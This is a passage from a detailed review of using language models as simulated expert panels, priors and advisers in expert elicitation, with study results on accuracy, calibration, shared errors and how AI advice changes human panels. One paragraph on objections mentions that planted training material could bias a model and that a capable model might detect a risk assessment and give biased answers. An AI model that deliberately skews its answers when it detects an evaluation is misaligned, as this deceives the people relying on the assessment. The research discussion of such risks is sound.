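With a language model, the user can rerun the whole process with one piece of evidence removed or one assumption changed. A human panel can't repeat the process independently of the first round, because the experts remember their earlier answers.

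### Tests on questions with known answers

Nobody can observe the true value of most quantities that organisers would ask such a panel to estimate. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested their panel on related quantities that others had already measured, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's rate, gave the panel the other agents' rates and asked it to estimate the hidden one.

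| Set of tasks | Correlation with true rates (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error from using the mean of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorization does not explain these results. Some Cybench scores were public before the models' training ended, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the scores without any context, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus by 13.4.

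The test is still easier than most real elicitations. If the panel knows that one agent solves 38% of the tasks and a weaker one solves 22%, it can place a third agent between them. A panel on nuclear accidents would have no list of similar reactors with known accident rates. The test also used only the first round of estimates, so it did not measure whether mediation and revision improve the answers.

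A second test measured how the estimates changed with the evidence provided. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, while descriptions of the tasks alone made little difference, so the panel's estimates relied heavily on information about other AI models from the model's training data. Results are likely to be worse on subjects that the training data barely covered.

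Making a good estimate requires responding to evidence by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to rerun a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added observations made since then, the model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this was the right amount.

### What agreement with a human panel can prove

The third test compared simulated panels with human ones. In a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

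The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Whether it passed therefore depends on which panel is the standard. If the second panel was right, GPT-5.1 and the first panel made a similar error.

Agreement was weaker on questions far from any known baseline. For 2050 under strong warming, the human experts' median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level was 120 mm, while both models gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In a ransomware study, experts estimated how many groups would attack if criminals had a very capable AI. From a baseline of 10 groups, the median rose to 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus.

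When the true value is unknown, agreement between a model and experts shows that the model can predict what experts would say, which is useful for a cheap preview of a panel's answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because models learn from the articles and reports that experts write and read, and both may repeat the same mistake. Disagreement gives the organiser a reason to look for the cause, but it does not prove that the model is wrong.

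In the ransomware study, for example, the worksheet listed 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the average loss among those who pay. Panellists had to estimate the second figure, but four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Opus panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The human experts used the correct figure throughout.

Mediation then made the Opus panel worse. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. That expert, the only one who had read the question correctly, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the original figure was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably factored in the chance of payment.

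Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers. The Opus panellists' written rationales never mentioned the multiplication, so anyone reading only those would have missed it. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000.

They present this as an advantage of simulated panels, since analysts can trace a mistake and rerun the study within minutes. That is true, but they had a human panel's answers for comparison. An organiser who had replaced the human panel would have seen only four similar estimates and one outlier, and could easily have trusted the four.

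### Using a model's estimate as a starting point

Some researchers ask language models for a prior distribution, which describes what an analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data. The analyst then combines this prior with the data, so the model's estimate matters less as observations accumulate.

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' priors with those of six psychologists and with December weather records for 25 cities. For the weather, Selby and colleagues calculated how many observations a simple statistical model would need to match the language model's prediction. Jackson and colleagues call the results mixed, because the models could produce informative priors but favoured well-documented places and subjects and were inconsistent with one another.

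*AutoElicit* (2024) combines a model's answers to many rephrasings of the same request into a prior. Priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 consistently led to better predictions than an uninformative prior. Priors from two small Llama models did worse than the uninformative prior on data about urinary tract infections and heart disease.

Beating an uninformative prior is a low standard, since statisticians have better methods for small datasets. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models' priors with the best of those methods on 18 problems with 20 data points each. The models' priors reduced prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and increased it by 9% to 57% on four.

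Another test used sales of New York homes from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. The model's prior cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 sales. On the 18 problems, a method that gave the prior less weight when the data contradicted it avoided most of the harm. Organisers of expert elicitation can rarely rely on that protection, because they seldom have enough data to correct a bad prior.

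### Ranges that are too narrow

Organisers need to know how uncertain an estimate is, and language models have been poor at indicating this. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, whose true answers were calculated from real datasets. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

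Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with about 10%. More reasoning did not improve accuracy across the models as a whole, although GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot. Extra reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider but not significantly more likely to contain the true value.

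Human experts' ranges are also too narrow, and in both cases the organiser can measure the problem with calibration questions. Hobor and colleagues corrected the models' ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers, and divide each error by the width of the range it gave.
2. Find the value q that about 95% of these ratios do not exceed.
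3. For each new question, extend the range by q times its original width on both sides of the best estimate.

If q is 2 and the model gives a best estimate of 35% with a range of 30% to 40%, the corrected range is 15% to 55%. The correction brought most sets of ranges close to the intended 95% coverage but made them much less informative.

The correction relies on the new questions being similar to the old ones. The models beat a flat answer of 50% on 89% of the personality questions, but on only 61% of the questions from an American health survey. Their median estimate on that survey was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A correction based on the personality questions could therefore leave the health ranges too narrow.

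These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Zou and Liu used more recent models and still found that the models' 95% ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true values, depending on the problem. So an organiser needs to check the model on the subject being studied rather than widen every range by the same amount.

### Do personas make a panel diverse?

Personas are meant to supply the variety that a human panel gets from its members' different training and experience. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. Mediation reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4.

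The choice of personas also made little difference to the panel's estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the malware study with five copies of a general "superforecaster" persona. This changed the estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues for the claim that expert personas improved models' estimates. But Selby and colleagues took that idea from earlier research and used it to design their prompts. Even if an expert persona makes a model more accurate, five personas may still make the same mistakes.

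Answers can also be similar because they are all correct, so measuring shared error requires questions with known answers. Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly features such as a home's size affect an outcome such as its price. Errors correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated answers, 0.92 to 0.99 when the request was reworded, and 0.89 to 0.99 even between the two companies' models.

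According to the formula for effective panel size, a panel whose errors correlate at 0.93 is equivalent to at most 1.08 independent experts, however many members it has. Consistent with this, Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

Treating such answers as independent also creates false confidence. Averaging 20 answers would make the range around the average about 4.5 times narrower than with one answer, but would not reduce the error that the answers share.

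Much of the shared error in this experiment arose because the language models reported how home prices vary with each feature on its own. Homes with more rooms also tend to be larger, and a statistical model is meant to separate the two effects. Changing the prompt did not fix this problem, but after Zou and Liu removed the common error, the correlations between models fell to between 0.09 and 0.78. The correlation may therefore be lower on questions without this problem. Most of the experiments used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, and Zou and Liu did not measure the correlation between the most capable models.

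An organiser who wants a simulated panel should use models from several companies before adding personas. Lorenz and Fritz also recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and the disagreement between models, since mediation narrows the final spread. Using several companies' models does not guarantee independence, however. Eight of the ten ransom panellists made the same mistake, even though they ran on two different models.

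### Filling in a large risk model

Simulated panels are most tempting when a risk model needs more estimates than any group of experts has time to make. SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, has used them to estimate how AI could change the risk of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a panel of five simulated cybersecurity experts, whose profiles Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write.

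The SaferAI team ran four checks before using the panel more widely. They tested whether it could judge the difficulty of hacking tasks, and whether it predicted that more capable AI would give attackers more help. They also changed the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences to see whether its estimates moved in the right direction, and compared the overall trends in its estimates with those of human experts.

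*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the simulated panel with human experts on the ransomware model. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But the simulated experts disagreed less with one another, and their estimates, unlike the human experts', did not always imply a higher risk when the AI could do harder tasks.

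The SaferAI team also warn that the simulated panel may underestimate total risk, because its answers resemble those of the more conservative human experts. Small biases compound when a model multiplies many estimates. If ten factors were each 6% too low, their product would be about 46% too low.

The same problem appeared in a study of urban flooding and heat. In *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate the probabilities in a network of causes and effects for measures such as green spaces and stormwater control. The probabilities were coherent, varied little between runs and produced a plausible ranking of risks. But they differed from the experts' probabilities, and in some tests the wrong values affected later parts of the network. Repeating a run can't reveal such an error,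 because the model is likely to make it again.

### The case for and against substitution

Specialists at the workshop on AI risk modelling compared three sources of estimates: subject experts, skilled forecasters and simulated experts. Suitable experts are scarce because estimating how AI changes the risk from ransomware, for example, requires knowledge of both criminal operations and current AI systems. Participants were unsure that skilled forecasters could replace them on such technical questions.

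Jackson and colleagues report several objections to replacing expert panels with language models. Nobody has shown that simulated experts are accurate in absolute terms on these risks, and human groups disagree so much that matching one of them is little evidence of accuracy. A model's estimates also reflect its training data, including any errors or material that someone planted to influence the model.

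Their most distinctive objection is that using a language model in AI risk modelling is circular, because it would be estimating the danger from systems like itself. If it misjudges what such systems can do, the mistake could affect every estimate in the risk model. A more capable model might also detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and give biased answers. This is a strong reason to keep independent human estimates in assessments of AI, but it doesn't apply to other subjects, such as ice sheets or food poisoning.

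Jackson and colleagues call for more validation of simulated experts and for methods that combine them with human experts. They give comparing different models a higher priority than comparing different prompts, and the measurements of persona diversity support that ranking.

The shortage of experts is a good reason to use a model for quantities nobody would otherwise estimate, but a weak reason to replace a panel the organiser could convene. If experts have time for only 20 of 200 quantities, the organiser can choose some of those 20 at random and compare the experts' answers with the model's. The comparison could reveal misread questions and consistent differences before they affect the other 180, though it would not prove that either the experts or the model are right.

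### Designs that keep human experts

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, by Cathy Speed and Ahmed Metwally at Google Research, uses AI so that a small human panel is enough. A human facilitator chooses and checks the sources, and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises them and answers the questions itself. About six senior experts give ratings and reasons.

Speed and Metwally tested Gemini in three phases. In the first, it reproduced 95% of the conclusions from six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. The researchers instructed it to use only sources available when the original experts met, but its training data may already have included some of the conclusions, and an instruction can't remove the effects of training.

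The second phase avoided part of this problem with a new panel. Six clinicians and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about treating chronic insomnia, and they agreed on the direction of the answer for 19 of them (95%). Gemini's reasons lacked the practical experience in the clinicians' answers. Since medical guidelines on insomnia already exist, this result is weak evidence of how well Gemini would match experts on subjects where they have published no settled view.

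In the third phase, panels of six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance running and 159 about strength and mixed training. Gemini's answers differed from the experts' on four of the 159, and all four required judgement about a person's circumstances. The sixth expert on each panel added no new kinds of reasons, which Speed and Metwally take as evidence that six were enough. This shows that the panels had covered the main arguments, but not that their ratings were accurate.

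The method also records why experts disagree. If one expert recommends a training plan for experienced runners and another opposes it for beginners, their ratings differ but their views may be compatible. The method classes this as "conditional consensus" and reports the conditions, which an average would hide. But the same facilitator chose the sources, classified the reasons and settled doubtful cases, so a second person should check those decisions.

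A simpler design uses the model as a "straw man" expert. The human panel can compare its own estimates with the model's or criticise the model's reasoning, but the model's estimate does not enter the aggregate. In summer 2025, a trial gave ten language models two questions from a SHELF exercise. Each model answered each question five times, using only a supplied file of evidence. The models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and the fall in UK deaths if fine-particle pollution met WHO guidelines.

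Every model gave a coherent first estimate with reasons, and their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. But when the protocol required the models to check their answers, about half of them sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning. One model regularly wrote more than 20,000 words, far more than experts could read during a meeting.

If human experts record their own estimates before seeing a language model's straw man, a mistake in it does less damage than the same mistake in a simulated panel's answer, because the experts still produce the result.

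## What happens to experts' judgements when they see an AI's estimate?

Seeing an AI's estimate usually makes a person's own estimate more accurate, though often still less accurate than the AI's. The effect on a panel can be worse, because experts who see the same estimate tend to take on the same error.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of the public, or of doctors choosing between two diagnoses. There appears to be no large experiment in which subject-matter experts gave probabilities with help from a 2026 AI system.

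### An experiment with a good and a bad assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people a chatbot to consult while they answered six forecasting questions. The experiment ran in November 2023, and a journal published it in 2025. The participants, who came from a recruitment site for online studies, forecast figures for the end of December, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. They could enter any number.

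Each participant received one of three assistants at random. The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The bad assistant was the same model, prompted to be overconfident and ignore these base rates. The control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

The researchers also asked the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants for forecasts of their own. The bad assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%, and always further from the truth than the good assistant's. The table shows how far the participants' forecasts were from the truth, in units of the spread of the control group's errors on each question.

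| Average error | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On all six questions, the good assistant reduced individuals' errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. One question, which asked for the Bitcoin network's hash rate (a measure of its computing power), had a large influence on this comparison. Some participants seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer from people with the bad assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians, which happened to put it closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by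 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference.

The confusion over prices is a good reason to leave the question out. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to do so after seeing the data, so the second comparison is weaker evidence than a planned one would be.

Even without the Bitcoin question, people with the bad assistant did better than the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. Even a biased assistant may also keep people from entering absurd forecasts. The control group's weak assistant may have hindered them, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no group without a chatbot. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain.

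The results on the flights question are evidence that people didn't simply copy the assistant's forecast. The bad assistant's forecast was 46% too high and the good one's was 4% too low, yet people with the bad assistant had the smaller average error (0.03 against 0.15). The quality of an assistant's advice may still matter, because the bad assistant's advice could do more harm to people who would not have made wild guesses without it.

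AI helped weaker forecasters no more than it helped stronger ones. In studies of consultants and customer-support staff, by contrast, AI helped the weakest workers most. But Schoenegger and colleagues measured skill with only a few short questions, so they could have missed a modest difference.

Schoenegger and colleagues also expected the assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and so reduce the accuracy of the group's median. Across all six questions, they found no such effect. Without the Bitcoin question, however, the bad assistant nearly doubled the median's error, from 0.15 to 0.28, while reducing individuals' errors by 29%. This is probably because wild guesses have little effect on a median, so preventing them helps individuals but not the group, while an assistant whose estimates are always too high raises everyone's forecasts and therefore the median. With five questions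 left, Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably say that the effect on groups is unclear.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves. They call this share the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

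Suppose an expert first gives an event a 20% chance, sees that an AI gives it 60%, and changes the estimate to 30%. The expert has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, an expert who moves from 58% to 62% after seeing 60% has a weight of 2.

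*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how advice changed people's forecasts. In a game, 69 people forecast figures for a city, such as applications to a grant programme, then saw advice and made a final forecast. The researchers had written the advice beforehand, but told participants that it came from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

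The average weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. A second method, which counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively. The city's AI had the lowest weight by the first method and the highest by the second, so the study gives little reason to think that the label mattered.

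How far people move toward an AI's estimate also varies with their confidence in themselves and in the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that people in photographs were over 21 and received an AI's recommendations. They put about 0.03 less weight on the AI for each additional 10 points of confidence in their own judgement, and about 0.03 more for each additional 10 points of accuracy they believed the AI had. This would be sensible if people knew how accurate they and the AI were, but experts on an elicitation panel rarely find out.

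How far an expert should move toward the AI's estimate depends, as in a statistical pool, on the relative size of their errors and how strongly those errors correlate. If the expert's typical error is 25% larger than the AI's and the errors correlate at 0.5, the expert should move 71% of the way. Moving only 40% of the way cuts the expert's squared error by about 35%, but leaves it about 2% higher than the AI's.

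### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

People can give a machine's output too much weight or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without adequate checking. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research going back to the 1990s, which suggests that the risk is greatest when people know that the AI generally outperforms them and are short of time, as an expert with 200 probabilities to estimate by Friday would be. Experts who see the AI's number before making their own estimate can also anchor on it, even if they don't trust the AI.

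The opposite failure is algorithm aversion. According to Liu and Sinchaisri's review, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that under some conditions people prefer advice from an algorithm, which is known as algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible, since people may trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

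That reaction is a particular problem in forecasting, where even a good forecaster often appears to be wrong. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will not happen. An expert who treats that miss as a blunder will start to ignore a well-calibrated system. The system's score over many questions is a fairer measure of its accuracy than a few memorable misses.

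When experts can't check whether an adviser is right, they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that agreement is a useful sign of reliability if the judgements are independent, but people who share a source of error can agree on the wrong answer. Experts could therefore come to trust a language model because it makes the same mistakes as they do, having been trained on the articles they learned from.

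Asking experts whether they liked the advice won't show how much it influenced them either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people's final donations were no different whether they had advice from an AI, a human or no one.

Berger and colleagues measured both failures in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with the person's own judgement in about a third of cases.

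| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | What people did | Correct answers lost, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | Switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time | About 14% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | Kept their own answer 80% of the time | About 3% |

By these figures, people lost about five times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. People who worry only about automation bias may therefore make the results worse by urging everyone to be sceptical. But which error does more harm depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been wrong in most of the disagreements, the same reluctance to follow its advice would have helped.

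### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which made it possible to test whether the combination did better than either alone, known as complementarity.

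They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
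| The same, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Human skill can make a difference. In one experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

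Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's advice made no significant difference. This is discouraging for those who hope a well-written rationale will help experts judge when to trust the AI's estimate.

In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, as a forecaster with an AI adviser would. But about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. A doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy, but a forecaster who said 20% can respond to an AI's 60% by saying 40%. This compromise can be more accurate than either estimate if the two have different errors, so complementarity should be easier to achieve in forecasting.

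The experiments also predate current AI systems, and their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one project. The finding about relative skill is probably the most useful for elicitation. Letting the person decide did the most harm when the AI was more accurate than the person, and many subject experts are less accurate than the best AI systems at forecasting short-term questions.

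### A pilot with newer models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested people with models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. The 77 participants were adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but each gave their own forecasts. The questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

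The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the four models averaged 0.055 on their own. Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they had used it:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Took its answer with little further thought | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

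The average for all 42 is about 0.136, barely better than for people without AI and far worse than for the models alone. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Ming suggests that the model strengthened their first opinion when it should have challenged it.

The three groups are weak evidence to base advice on, because Ming defined them after the experiment and two of them have only nine members each. The people who supposedly took the AI's answers also scored worse than the weakest of the four models (0.071), so they can't simply have copied those answers. Ming writes that the most successful group matched or beat the market, but the market's score of 0.035 was slightly better than the group's. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one that would assign people to ways of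 using AI where possible.

### What a shared adviser does to a panel

An AI's estimate can affect a panel very differently from its members. Suppose 12 experts have errors of equal size that correlate at 0.2. They all see the estimate of an AI that is as accurate as one of them, with errors unrelated to theirs. Each expert then moves the same share of the way towards it, w. If e is an expert's first error and a is the AI's error, the expert's new error is:

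(1 − w)e + wa

Averaging the 12 answers reduces the first part but not the second, because all 12 experts have taken on the same AI error.

| Weight of advice (w) | Each expert's squared error | Panel average's squared error | Correlation between experts' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 32% lower | 21% lower | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 48% lower | 4% lower | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 50% lower | 19% higher | 0.60 |
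| 0.8 | 32% lower | 144% higher | 0.95 |

An individual expert does best by moving halfway towards the AI's estimate. If all 12 do this, each halves their squared error, but the panel becomes less accurate than if nobody had seen the AI's estimate. By the formula for effective panel size, the panel goes from the equivalent of 3.75 independent experts to about 1.6. People tend to give advice too little weight, which makes them less accurate as individuals but can therefore protect a panel's accuracy.

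The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were as accurate as the whole panel's average, experts who moved halfway towards its estimate would halve the panel's squared error. The best systems may be that accurate on short-term questions with plenty of public evidence. For a question that will never resolve, an organiser can't tell whether the AI is that accurate.

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found the same conflict in experiments. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

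Shared advice can make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found that help from AI during the task made individuals more accurate and their remaining errors more varied. An index of shared errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7, and combining several people's diagnoses helped more than it did without AI. This is probably because people were already making the same mistakes on the same difficult cases, and the AI corrected some of those mistakes. An AI adviser may therefore help a panel most when its members tend to make the same mistakes and the AI does not.

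There is little evidence on whether AI has already made forecasts within real forecasting communities more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those a language model would give, but no significant effect remained after Spiro accounted for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it used forecasts from early 2023, when few people can have been using AI to forecast.

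### Getting a private estimate first

The simplest remedy is to have every expert record an estimate before seeing the AI's. The organiser can then calculate each expert's weight of advice and check whether the spread of estimates has shrunk, although this does not stop the second estimates from converging.

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version that never shows anyone the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers reconstructed this procedure from people's unaided judgements and found that it beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

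The comparison is not entirely fair, because the procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. By these averages, the second person gave the correct answer in about 21% of all cases, the same share as if the organiser had followed the AI in every disagreement. So the procedure's advantage over AI advice does not mean the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone.

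*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the procedure to geopolitical forecasts by turning each probability into a yes or a no. This would not suit most elicitations, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. An organiser could instead ask another expert for an independent estimate whenever the panel and the AI differ by more than a set amount.

An expert's private estimate is independent only if the expert has not already asked a chatbot. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in ten such rounds and three obtained it every time. On a remote panel, some private estimates could share an AI's error while others do not. Organisers need to ask experts whether they have consulted a chatbot, because nobody sees who does.

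### Showing the reasons without the number

If experts see an AI's arguments but not its estimate, they have no number to anchor on and must decide for themselves how much each argument matters. The direct evidence for this is poor. In a separate part of Ming's study, 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Those who would otherwise have taken the model's answers scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at only 1 to 2 out of 10.

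The control assistant in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues also gave no forecasts, and its users did worst. But it was a much weaker model than the other two, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect of withholding numbers. Withholding the AI's estimate may also deprive an expert of useful information if the estimate is more accurate than the AI's reasons make it seem.

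This remedy makes most sense when the reasons contain facts that an expert can check, such as a missing study or a misread definition. It does less to keep the panel's judgements diverse, because a persuasive but mistaken argument can mislead all the experts in the same direction.

### Giving experts different models

If the experts consult different models, they might not all take on the same error. In the example above, the panel's squared error rose by 19% when 12 experts moved halfway towards one model. If the organiser divided them between three equally accurate models whose errors correlated at 0.3, the panel's squared error would fall by 25%. If their errors correlated at 0.77, it would still rise by 4%.

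Spiro measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. Chance in how the questions resolved inflates that figure, as it would for any yes-or-no questions, and the models are older. But Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) report in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models still make highly correlated predictions. Their best combinations used accurate models that differed from the rest, and Grok 4 was particularly useful for that reason.

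An organiser may preserve more diversity by giving each expert's AI assistant different evidence than by using different brands of assistant. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, groups of AI agents are less prone to herding when each agent receives its own set of documents. That result may not carry over to people. Fügener and colleagues found that a related idea, personalising the AI's advice to each person, worked well for both individuals and simulated groups.

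Another remedy is to show each expert estimates from several models at once. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) points out that several advisers can cancel one another's errors, but a majority can also pressure people to conform. An expert who sees three similar AI estimates may take them for three independent opinions.

### Delaying the advice until the second round

In two-round protocols, the organiser can withhold the AI's estimate until after the first round, then show it with the panel's answers. The experts then begin with their own evidence, and their first discussion is about disagreements between people. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants followed this order, and in the first part of the game their average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after they saw the advice. But no group revised its forecasts without advice or saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether the order helped.

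A delay also doesn't solve the problem of the shared adviser, because all the experts still see the same estimate before giving their final answers. An organiser who mainly wants the AI's information in the result can hide its estimate from the experts and pool it with the panel's average at the end. In the example with 12 experts, giving the AI a fifth of the weight in that pool has the same effect as having every expert move a fifth of the way towards the AI's estimate, and cuts the panel's squared error by 21%. Pooling also lets the organiser set the weight instead of leaving it to each expert, some of whom may move most of the way.

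## Can AI write the questions, gather the evidence and run the discussion?

An AI tool can change a panel's result without giving an estimate, by deciding which questions the experts answer, what they read and what they hear from one another. Current tools write short-term forecasting questions with few flaws and usually resolve them correctly after the event. It is much less well established that they can gather evidence or lead a discussion well enough for an expert panel. Their most troublesome mistakes are often omissions, because nobody can find those by reading the tool's output.

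### Writing the questions

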